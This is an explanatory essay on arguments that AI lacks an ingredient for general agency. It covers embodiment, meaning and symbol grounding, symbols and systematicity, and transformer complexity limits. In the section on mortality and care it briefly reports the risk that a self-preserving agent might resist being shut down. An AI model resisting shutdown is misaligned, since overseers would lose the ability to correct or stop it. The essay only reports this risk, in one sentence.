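# Arguments that AI lacks an essential ingredient for general agency, and how they have fared

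## What a missing-ingredient argument claims

A missing-ingredient argument is an argument that some kind of system cannot reach general agency because it lacks one specific property. General agency means the ability to pursue goals over long periods, across many kinds of task and in unfamiliar situations. Most adult humans have this ability, but a chess program does not, however well it plays. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have made such arguments about machines since the first computers, and in recent years mostly about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. They disagree about what is missing. Some say it is a living body or senses, some an internal model of the world or feedback loops inside the network, and others the ability to keep learning from experience.

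They also disagree about how much the lack matters. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Other critics think only that today's designs will not achieve it, and a few have founded companies on that belief. The online AI publication Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that investors have put over $1 billion into AMI Labs, the company of Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun. AMI Labs aims to build systems that predict the consequences of actions. David Silver, who led research on trial-and-error learning at Google DeepMind, has raised a similar sum for a company whose systems would not imitate human data at all.

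### How developers build a current agent

Critics now mostly have one kind of machine in view, and many of their arguments turn on details of its construction.

An AI system of this kind is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers forward. The connections between units have strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody writes rules for the network by hand. When the network's output is wrong during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little, and over a very large number of adjustments the network learns to pick out useful patterns in its data.

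Nearly all language models use a network design called the transformer, introduced in 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to each token and mixes in information from them in proportion to the scores. A small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

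Training begins with text on a vast scale, often trillions of tokens. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity to be maximised as

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, the network can use the k tokens before it, and Θ stands for all the weights. Making L large means giving high probability to the words that people wrote next. Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes well-scored behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the checking. This training has made models much better at using a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out and then reads as input to its next steps. After training,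 the developers freeze the weights.

The finished model works only from those weights and from its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold (van Duijn and colleagues call it a harness), software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns to act. The scaffold places a goal and a list of tools in the context window, and the model writes a command, such as one to open a web page or run a program. The scaffold carries out the command and adds the result to the window, and the model reads it and writes another command. This repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. Notes saved to a file can keep information available after the window is full.

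In late 2026, an agent of this kind can work for days on a loosely specified engineering problem while directing hundreds of subordinate agents, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its newest public model. The page also lists a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an agent does a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. Staff at METR, which published those findings, had models design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

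### The three premises

Write X for the missing property and S for the kind of system. The common form is then:

1. General agency requires X.
2. Systems of kind S lack X.
3. S will not acquire X by being developed along present lines.

Therefore S, developed along present lines, will not reach general agency.

Suppose someone in 1890 had argued that machines would never fly because flight requires feathers, machines have no feathers, and engineers who keep working in wood, canvas and steel will never produce any. Both claims about machines were true and still are, but the argument fails because flight doesn't require feathers.

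The conclusion depends on every premise. Without the requirement, the other premises only describe a difference between machines and birds. If S already has X, it meets the requirement, and whether it could acquire X later is irrelevant. If S lacks X today but might gain it next year, it follows only that today's S falls short.

People tend to leave out the premise about the future, perhaps because the other two seem sufficient. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) asked sceptics to name a feature X that language models lack and to show that a system without X probably isn't conscious. (Consciousness is different from agency, but the same form of argument applies to both.) He considered six candidates for X: biology, senses and a body, models of the world and of oneself, recurrent processing, a central workspace through which parts of a mind share information,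 and unified agency. After weighing them, he put his confidence that the models of the day were conscious somewhere under 10 percent. He thought 25 percent or more was reasonable for successors within a decade, because developers could supply every item on the list except, perhaps, biology.

### Claims about what a system can do and claims about what to call it

"Machines cannot fly" can be read as a capability claim or a constitutive claim. A capability claim is about what a system will or will not be able to do, so tests can refute it. On this reading, the sentence means that no machine will carry a passenger across the sea. A constitutive claim is about whether what the system does counts as the real thing, however well it performs. On this reading, a machine in the air isn't flying, because only living creatures fly and an aeroplane is merely flown. An aeroplane that carries a passenger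 across the Atlantic refutes the capability claim but not the constitutive one.

Writers on AI make both kinds of argument. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) makes an almost purely constitutive one. It accepts that treating a language model as if it had beliefs and desires may be a good way to predict its behaviour, but denies that this gives the model beliefs that mean anything to the model itself, or the authorship that moral responsibility requires. *Transforming Agency* (2024) calls ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" without autonomous agency, yet grants that it can perform tasks that have a purpose and a structure. A forecaster could fully accept both positions without changing any predictions, though the positions may matter a great deal for questions of blame and moral standing.

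Whether an AI system counts as an agent depends largely on how agency is defined. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that the standard philosophical theory ties agency to mental states such as beliefs and desires. They set that theory aside and consider whether a system interacts with its surroundings, runs without step-by-step control, adapts, and directs its behaviour towards goals. They find that systems built on large models are more agentic by these four conditions than any earlier AI. Someone who keeps the standard theory can agree on every fact about such a system's behaviour and still say it has no agency.

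Problems arise when an author argues for one kind of claim and concludes the other. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares a language model to a courtroom recording, which can reproduce a witness's words without being bound by any duty to tell the truth. This is a constitutive claim, so it would stand even if the model behaved exactly like an agent. The paper also claims that the resemblance breaks down in new situations, under hostile pressure and where objectives conflict. That is a capability claim and needs its own evidence. The studies cited for it date from 2022 and 2023, several generations of models ago.

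Capability claims have a difficulty too, because a test can be flawed. Landgrebe and Smith dispute the high scores of language models on these grounds. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a well-known programming test that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. The objection is fair, but while memorised answers raise a score, some of the flawed problems had rejected correct solutions, which lowers it.

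### Three strengths of "requires"

The word "requires" is similarly ambiguous. In its strongest sense, it means that no system could do without X. Flight has requirements of this kind. It follows from mechanics that a heavier-than-air craft needs an upward force at least equal to its weight to stay up. Feathers are not required in this sense, since bats and insects fly without them. Birds' use of feathers is a fact about how one group of animals came to fly.

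In a third sense, a system can work without X, but with disadvantages. Feathers are light, they change the shape of the wing, and the bird grows new ones. An aeroplane flies without feathers, but its wings are rigid, it needs a powerful engine and a long runway, and it cannot land on a branch.

Each sense calls for different evidence and supports a different conclusion. The strongest needs an argument from the nature of the task, and a single counterexample defeats it. Surveys of animals cannot establish it, and because animals share ancestors, they are not fully independent cases. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence may not need a body even though every intelligent agent known so far is a living organism with one. They accept a practical version of the claim, however. They call the poverty of digital environments a "practical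 constraint, not a theoretical one", and concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies. If they are right, a critic could correctly predict that systems with bodies will come first and still be wrong that intelligence requires a body.

Landgrebe and Smith say "impossible", so they need the strongest sense. Part of their evidence is that intoxication and brain disease damage thought even though they disturb only some of the brain's processes, which suggests that intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system working. But damage of this sort shows what brains depend on and is very little evidence of what a machine would need, just as a bird's inability to fly with clipped flight feathers is very little evidence of what an aircraft needs.

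Landgrebe and Smith's mathematical argument goes further. A system that learns from data can expect to do as well in future as in training only if future data come from the same probability distribution as the training data. Human life keeps changing, so this condition fails, and good results in training do not guarantee good results later. This is correct, but it does not show that the system will fail, and people who learn from their own past have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people do not work from a model fitted to data in the first place. That may be true, but then their claim of impossibility needs a basis other than the missing guarantee.

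### How such an argument can fail, or succeed and only delay

A missing-ingredient argument can fail because the ingredient makes no difference to behaviour, just as an aeroplane can cross the sea without feathers. Such an argument may still survive as a constitutive claim, meaning a claim that the ingredient is part of what general agency is.

Another is that S already has X, perhaps under a different description. Suppose the critic of 1890 now says that by "feathers" he meant any light surface that holds a creature up by pushing air downwards. Flight in air may well need such a surface, but a glider's canvas wing is one. No single meaning of "feathers" makes it true both that flight requires them and that machines lack them, because machines don't need literal feathers and already have the broader kind.

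Arguments about AI slide between meanings in this way. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Ali Hasan quotes a reply to the charge that language models lack a world model. According to the reply, a system has a world model if it can work out how things would go under different conditions. By that standard, a language model that answers such questions well has one. Hasan objects that the reply ignores John Searle's argument that a system could give all the right answers by following rules and understand nothing. Someone who uses "world model" to mean whatever Searle thought was missing can still deny that machines have one, but will then have to show that a system needs it to act well.

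The meaning of S can also shift. "Language models have no lasting memory" is roughly true of a network with frozen weights, but not of the system that performs the tasks, which is the same network inside a scaffold that saves notes and reads them back.

The remaining way for the argument to fail is that somebody adds X. If flight had needed feathers, engineers could have added them to aircraft. Whether that would count as development "along present lines" depends on what the phrase covers, which critics of language models often don't specify. LeCun words his claim carefully: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." (LLMs are large language models, and scaling means making them bigger and training them on more data.) Because of the word "just", the sentence could be true and human-level AI could still arrive soon, since developers already do more than scale. They train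 by reward and build scaffolds, and Transformer reports that even the companies that scale hardest are looking for other designs.

An argument can also have true premises but bear only on when general AI will arrive, not whether it will. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, lists six problems that it says bigger models will not solve, including continual learning (learning lastingly from new experience without losing old skills), planning at several levels of detail, and reliability. According to the post, general AI will take as long as solving these problems does, which is hard to predict, and the list itself gives no information about how long that will be. Similarly, a critic in 1895 who said that flying machines lacked a light enough engine and a means of control in the air, rather than feathers, would have been right, but the Wright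 brothers flew eight years later.

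## The case that goals and meaning need a living or sensing body

Many critics think the missing ingredient is biological. Some argue that only a living thing can have goals of its own. Others argue that words mean nothing to a machine that has never perceived the things they stand for. If both are right, a language model asked to book a flight neither wants to book it nor knows what a flight is. It might still be able to book the flight, but the critics disagree about that.

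### Self-production and goals of one's own

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) bases the argument from life on three differences between organisms and algorithms. He defines an algorithm as any sequence of precisely defined operations, which includes everything that runs on an ordinary computer.

Organisms continually make and maintain their own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis. In a cell, chemical reactions make proteins and other large molecules. The proteins work only after folding into the right shape, and they fold properly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. Proteins in the cell's outer membrane, made by the same reactions, control that composition by letting some substances through and keeping others out. Each process depends on the others, and a cell that stops making its own parts dies.

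Jaeger derives goals from this loop. A cell has to work constantly to stay in existence, and in that sense it has a goal, staying alive, that nobody gave it. Swimming towards food serves this goal, which the cell can have without thoughts or intentions. People choose an algorithm's target function, which measures its success, and supply its data and computer. The algorithm does no work to stay in existence, and someone can store it for ten years, reload it and find that it performs exactly as before.

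Cells also differ from computers in having no division between hardware and software. Engineers keep the two apart so that one computer can run any program. In a cell, DNA is a little like software and the enzymes that read it are a little like hardware, but the cell builds those enzymes by reading its DNA. The enzymes then fold through physics, without instructions in the DNA. An organism therefore grows its own means of sensing and acting, which serve its own goals from the start. A program depends on sensors and motors that engineers attach for their own purposes, so Jaeger thinks that installing it in a robot would not give it goals of its own.

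Organisms also live in what Jaeger, following the statistician Leonard Savage, calls a large world. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite start and end and a finite set of possible steps between them. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and an organism must work out what its problem is before it can solve it. That requires picking out what is relevant, which Jaeger argues no algorithm can do in general. To search for the relevant facts, an algorithm would need to know where to search, which also depends on what is relevant, and so on without end. In his view, an organism escapes this regress because it can die. Food and poison therefore matter to a bacterium, and evolution has given it ways of telling them apart. He concludes that an algorithm has no basis for forming a goal, because nothing matters to it.

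Jaeger counts seven features of general intelligence. He accepts that people can formalize reasoning, problem solving and part of learning, which means stating them as exact rules for a machine to follow. He thinks that nobody can formalize the other four:

- using common-sense knowledge
- setting and adjusting one's own goals
- dealing with ambiguity and ill-defined situations
- creating new representations of what one has learned

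He concludes from this that algorithms only mimic agency and that nobody should call them agents, which is a constitutive claim. He also makes two capability claims, that algorithms cannot compete with people in situations that call for these four abilities, and that artificial general intelligence, if it ever comes, will come from a biological laboratory. He supported these capability claims partly by pointing to how little progress researchers had made on the four abilities since the 1950s.

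The capability claim has held up poorly, at least on ambiguity. Anthropic reports that agents built on its newest public model can work for days on loosely specified engineering problems, which are ill-defined. I think Jaeger goes wrong in inferring from a well-defined target that the problems must be well-defined too.

Predicting the next token is as well defined a task as chess, but the text to be predicted includes vague requests, half-finished plans and puns, so a network that predicts it well has to cope with vagueness. The regress argument about relevance has a similar weakness. It may rule out a procedure guaranteed to find what is relevant, but bacteria have no such procedure either. They have evolved responses that usually work, and training might give a network such responses too.

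All three differences share the idea that an algorithm's goals come from outside. The main reply is that where a goal comes from does not determine how well anyone can pursue it. An accountant asked to find an error in her employer's books did not choose the task and may not care about it, but she can still pursue it for months, set herself smaller goals along the way and notice when the instructions make no sense. Ma and Narayanan hold that an uncaring program that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. They treat survival as one difficult, long-lasting goal among others. Organisms needed intelligence because survival is hard, and a digital agent with an equally demanding goal in an equally complex environment would need it too.

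Jaeger could answer that the accountant is alive and has her own goals to guide her when her instructions don't cover a situation. An agent with only a narrow instruction would stop at that point. But a broad instruction, such as to keep a company's software running, leaves few situations uncovered. And neither the bacterium nor the program chose its goal, though they do differ in where the goal came from, since the bacterium's arises from its own organization.

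### Mortality and care

Jaeger accepts that a computer can simulate self-production but expects any simulation to fall short of what organisms can do. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They also trace some abilities of living things to their fragility, but conclude that engineers should build fragile agents, starting with simulated ones.

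They describe two conditions, named after terms from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means the agent is part of its environment, so events can damage or change its sensors, its limbs and even its decision-making process. "Being-towards-death" means that unless the agent keeps working to prevent it, it will drift into a state from which it cannot recover. Losing a video game is not death in this sense, because the program can usually just start again.

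An agent that has to avoid such a state for a long time does well to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues express this through empowerment, which is roughly how much influence an agent's actions have over what happens next. The standard definition is

E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that follows, and I is their mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different states has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A dead agent has an empowerment of zero because it can't affect which state follows.

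The argument then holds that an agent must learn what causes what to keep its options open as circumstances change, and that causal knowledge carries over to new situations better than habits learned for a single task. The argument also gives the agent a reason to care for others, since they can open up or close off its options and it often benefits from keeping them safe and capable. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent without a fixed boundary between itself and the world may come to treat a reliable partner as part of what it must protect.

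The experiment they consider most relevant to care gives this last step only limited support. Two simulated agents each had to keep their internal condition in balance to survive. Agents did not help when they could only observe their partner's condition, but did when that condition was also part of their own drive. Mortality alone did not produce care, so the experimenters had to build in concern for the partner.

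Unlike most of the critics here, Christov-Moore and colleagues are mainly concerned with performance. They say that current systems cope badly with unfamiliar conditions, and that agents acting alone in open-ended domains for hours or days will probably need more of the sensitivity that makes organisms vulnerable. Software agents already work for days without it. The claim may still hold in the physical settings they mainly discuss, such as elderly care and disaster response, where an agent's body can fail. They acknowledge that their proposal carries a risk, because an agent with a drive to preserve itself might resist being shut down.

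### The Chinese room

The argument from meaning does not depend on what an agent wants. Its most famous version is a thought experiment in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle had in mind a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story never mentions this, because its designers had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story.

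Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He uses an English rulebook to work out which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches background information, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands out answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese.

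Searle has done everything a computer does when it runs the program. If that were enough for understanding, he would now understand Chinese, but he doesn't. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his terms, the program has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean).

According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese even though Searle does not. He is only one part of it, along with the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

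This answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. Suppose a weak chess player memorized a strong chess program and had enough time to work through it in his head. The procedure would beat grandmasters, although he could not explain its moves. A defender of the systems reply can say that understanding Chinese may likewise belong to the procedure rather than the man. Searle can respond that the procedure plays chess well without understanding it. The thought experiment does not settle the disagreement, because each side describes the memorized procedure according to its own theory.

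Who is right hardly matters for forecasting what AI will be able to do. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so his conclusion is only about what understanding is, not about how well a machine can perform. He says his adding machine can calculate although it understands nothing. He also remarks that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Calculation differs from rain here, because a simulated calculation gives the same sum as a real one. Someone who needs a sum, a translation or a plan can use the result whether or not the machine understands it.

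Searle doesn't think senses would help either. If some of the Chinese symbols came from a robot's camera and others moved its legs, he would still be manipulating symbols without knowing what they stood for. He thinks a machine would need the same causal powers as a brain, and he leaves open whether something other than neurons could have them.

### Symbol grounding

Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepted Searle's conclusion about symbols but thought the senses could supply the missing grounding, which is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for outside the system of symbols. Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as codebreakers do, by using what they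 know about the world. Harnad thinks someone with no first language never could, even with all of Chinese literature to read. A language model trained only on text is in much the same position.

Harnad proposes to build meaning up from perception. The lowest layer consists of copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. These are enough to tell two sights apart, but not to recognize a horse. For that, the system needs a further layer that keeps only the features by which one can distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else that looks similar. It can then attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once it has some names of this kind, it can combine them:

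zebra = horse & stripes

Someone who had learned to recognize horses and stripes could use this description to identify a zebra at first sight. Only the basic words need a direct link to the senses, and the other words get their meaning from them. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the distinguishing features.

Harnad makes cautious claims about performance. In a note, he says that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind. If symbols alone could produce all the intelligent performance that AI researchers want, he argues, nobody would need the symbols to mean anything to the machine. But he suspected that the lack of grounding was harming performance. A program of the time might describe a scene well but fail to infer that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Harnad expected more such blunders however many rules programmers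 added.

Harnad was writing about programs that people had built from explicit symbols and rules. Language models are neural networks, which he thought escape the grounding problem as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. But the networks he had in mind learned from sensory input, whereas language models start with text. So neither his prediction about blunders nor his exemption for networks applies directly to language models.

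### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which connects those forms to something outside language, above all to what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts replying to one of the islanders itself. Small talk goes well. When the islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can send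 back praise, because praise had followed similar messages. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

The story makes two claims, that the octopus never learned what the words mean and that it will fail when a situation is new and the answer matters. Current language models give usable advice in emergencies like the islander's, perhaps because they learn from trillions of tokens, including a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons, while the octopus had only two people's messages. If so, the octopus fails because it has seen too little text, and the story does not show that text is the wrong kind of thing to learn from. Bender and Koller could reply that the question is no longer new to such a model, and that the model would fail a harder one. That may be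 true, but people also fail in strange enough situations, so the test would then measure a difference of degree between models and people.

Emily Bender still holds that chatbots only manipulate linguistic form, and that readers imagine the mind behind it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, a simpler program from 1966 that also only manipulated form, using simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist. If a user typed "You hate me", ELIZA could ask what made the user think so. People confided in it anyway. Bender explains that we make sense of language by imagining what its author was trying to convey, and that we do this by reflex even when there is no author.

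Readers' tendency to imagine an intention behind text explains well why a chatbot can seem to care about its user, but it is less useful for explaining correct answers that the user did not already know. A reader can imagine an intention behind instructions for repairing a pump, but whether the instructions work does not depend on what the reader imagines.

Bender also doubts the evidence for AI capabilities. Developers infer them from finite sets of test questions, and she considers this inference unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its answers. Her caution about tests is reasonable, since a system can do well on a test for reasons that do not carry over to other work. But she asks for too much in requiring a theory, because doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieves pain decades before anyone could explain how.

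### Meaning from use and from causes

Some philosophers deny that meaning has to come through the senses. On one view, knowing what a word means consists in drawing the right inferences with it, applying it in the right circumstances and accepting correction. Ma and Narayanan cite Reto Gubelmann, who argues that language models can refer to the world without a body or senses, because the norms of language use are enough. One objection is that people also use words to deal with things. Someone who can discuss red at length but cannot pick out a red ball is missing part of the word's use. On this view, a model with only text has some of a word's meaning, and it gains more when it can act. For example, a model that writes a command to delete a file, and then finds the file gone, is using "delete" to act as well as to converse.

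Another reply is that writing is causally connected to the things it describes. People wrote about horses because they had seen them, or had read or heard the words of people who had, so their writing carries information about horses. A network trained to predict this writing may develop internal states that correspond to facts about horses, and those states would be linked to real horses through the writers. According to Ma and Narayanan, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière similarly hold that models trained only on text can have states that are about things beyond the text.

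Harnad's imaginary learner also has such a causal link, since people who knew the world wrote the dictionary. Harnad would presumably object that the learner cannot use the link to identify a horse. The disagreement is about whether a system must itself be able to identify what its symbols stand for. A forecaster can ask the narrower question of whether a system's internal states carry accurate information and affect what it does, which experiments can answer.

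### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan take a middle position. They define intelligence by motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They say prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone, but the other three need it. An agent cannot be motivated unless some states of its environment count as better than others, and it cannot learn causes unless it can act and observe what changes. The environment can be anything outside the symbols that responds consistently to actions, so it need not be physical.

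They illustrate this with an imaginary language-model agent on the internet, with files for memory, the ability to write its own tools, and a human helper who does only what the agent requests. The helper gives the agent the goal of earning a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent might look for paid programming work, sell small pieces of software, compare the returns and put more effort into whatever pays best. It could do this without a body, though it would need a person to transfer money or get past checks for bots.

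This argument is about capability, and it depends on a broad meaning of "grounding". A present-day agent that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects its code already has grounding in this sense. Critics may be right that intelligence requires this kind of grounding, but then they cannot say that all language-model agents lack it. If they mean a connection to the world through the senses, they need a separate argument that work on a computer requires one.

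Physical work is a harder problem for Ma and Narayanan. They allow that an intuitive grasp of the physical world might need a body, but reply that a system could be intelligent without one, which is true by their definition. However, general agency covers many kinds of task, and an agent that could run a business but not load a dishwasher would have a large gap in its abilities. Ma and Narayanan also think a system could in theory learn physical intuition from images and sound, though far less efficiently than with a body.

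### Consciousness and intelligence

A theory can tie the mind closely to life without predicting that machines will perform badly. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He calls a system conscious if being that system feels like something. He says his view involves no "neo-vitalistic magic", meaning no special force in living matter.

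Seth defines intelligence separately from consciousness, adopting a definition of it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, a machine could in principle be highly intelligent and feel nothing. But he suggests that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. That would be a claim about capability, and anyone using it in a forecast would have to say which tasks a machine without consciousness will fail.

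## The case that planning needs symbols, recurrence or a world model

Other critics object to how language models compute, rather than to their not being alive or conscious, so they mostly make capability claims. They doubt that the models can plan, which means working out a series of actions that will lead to a goal. Someone planning a delivery round has to apply general rules to particular parcels, keep track of where everything is after each move, and predict what a move will do before making it. Critics argue that applying rules requires symbols, keeping track requires recurrence (feeding a network's state back into itself), and prediction requires a world model.

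### Symbols and rules

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* against the idea that neural networks explain how people think. Their main evidence was systematicity, which *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* describes as roughly the idea that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by the structure of thoughts. If the thought that John loves Mary has separate parts for John, Mary and loving, and separate places for the lover and the loved, then swapping John and Mary produces the thought that Mary loves John. Similarly, a rule for inferring "P" from "P and Q" applies whatever P and Q are, so a person who can use it to reason about the weather can also use it to reason about the price of fish. A neural network need not have this structure. It could have one unit for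 "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", and could have either without the other.

Someone could build a network whose states have parts and whose connections apply rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such a network would only be a way of running a symbol system, much as transistors are. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematic thought, they fail as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing symbols, they are no alternative to the symbolic theory.

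The dilemma matters much more to a theorist of the human mind than to a forecaster. A network that implemented symbols would have the ability in question, and it would plan equally well even if it counted as "only an implementation". To draw a conclusion about what networks can do, a critic must also claim that training will not lead them to implement symbols.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for something close to that since the late 1990s. One of his examples is a person who sees a few binary numbers, each paired with an answer:

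0010 → 0010
0100 → 0100
1010 → 1010

In the examples, each number is paired with itself, and every number ends in 0. When asked what goes with 1111, most people answer 1111 because they have picked up the rule f(x) = x, which holds for any x. A simple network with one input unit and one output unit for each digit answers 1110, because the last digit in its examples was always 0.

The error comes from how such a network learns. Training changes each connection by an amount

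Δw = η · δ · x

where η is the learning rate, δ measures the error at the output and x is the input passing through the connection. The last input digit was always 0, so x was 0 and the connections from that digit never changed. Meanwhile the right answer for the last output digit was always 0, so training taught that unit to give 0 whatever the other digits were. The person learned one rule for all numbers, and the network learned a separate habit for each digit.

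This failure depends on the network having separate connections for each digit. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in the text, so what it learns about copying one digit can apply to the next. Marcus's broader claim is that larger networks still fail on cases far enough outside their training examples. That is harder to test, because nobody knows exactly what a large model's training data cover.

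Marcus's remedy is a neurosymbolic system, which joins a neural network to a program that handles explicit symbols. In the delivery example, the program could store this rule:

move(x, a, b)
requires: x is at a
result: x is at b and no longer at a

The rule works for a parcel that arrived this morning as well as for any other. Its weakness is that somebody has to write it. *Transformer* describes how AI researchers in the 1970s turned doctors' knowledge into hundreds of if-then rules, but the rules left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. A neural network could help by translating an untidy request into the symbols the rules need.

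Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, founded Unreasonable Labs to build systems of this kind. Cao compares a language model to a very dense net that always has some small holes. Cao thinks a network with fixed weights can recombine what it has stored but not invent truly new concepts. In an early demonstration, the company's system had to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. But scientists had been publishing work on such lattices for decades. When a writer and an editor at the publication Transformer gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, it produced similar designs that looked passable to them. So the demonstration gives little reason to think the symbols added anything.

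### A fixed number of layers

A transformer sends each token through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. A model with 80 layers therefore does at most 80 steps in sequence before it produces its next token. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates an internal state after each, so an input twice as long gets twice as many steps.

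The difference matters when each step depends on the result of the step before. Suppose Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma are in rooms 1 to 5. If Alice and Bob swap rooms, and then Bob and Carl do, Alice ends up in room 2, Bob in room 3 and Carl in room 1. If Bob and Carl swap first, Alice ends up in room 3, Bob in room 1 and Carl in room 2. The order of the swaps matters, so counting them is not enough. A light switch is simpler, because one only needs to know whether the number of flips was odd or even, and a network can count the flips all at once.

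A recurrent network can follow the swaps by storing the current arrangement and updating it after each swap. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, found that simple recurrent networks learned the task with a single layer, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. Two newer designs, S4 and Mamba, also failed to learn it. They look recurrent because they keep a running state as they process text, but that state changes in too simple a way to track the swaps.

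Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, had already proved that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming that each number inside the transformer has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. These circuits must have a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and their number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input's length. With numbers as short as the proof assumes, a few layers of gates can do the arithmetic in each transformer layer. Since the transformer has a fixed number of layers, so does the whole circuit.

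A second class, NC¹, allows the number of layers of gates to grow with the logarithm of the input length, though each gate takes only two inputs. In 1989, David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. (With four objects or fewer, one can split the task into stages in which order does not matter, so counting is enough.) If a transformer could track five objects through lists of rearrangements of every length, NC¹ and TC⁰ would be the same class.

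The limit on tracking swaps depends on the assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and colleagues point out that nobody has shown even one problem solvable in polynomial time to lie outside TC⁰. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof gives no technique for separating the ordinary complexity classes. A month earlier, OpenAI had refuted another unproved assumption on which researchers had based many results about hard problems, as Fortnow reported on the same blog in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation has no direct bearing on TC⁰ and NC¹, but it is a reason not to treat TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as a fact.

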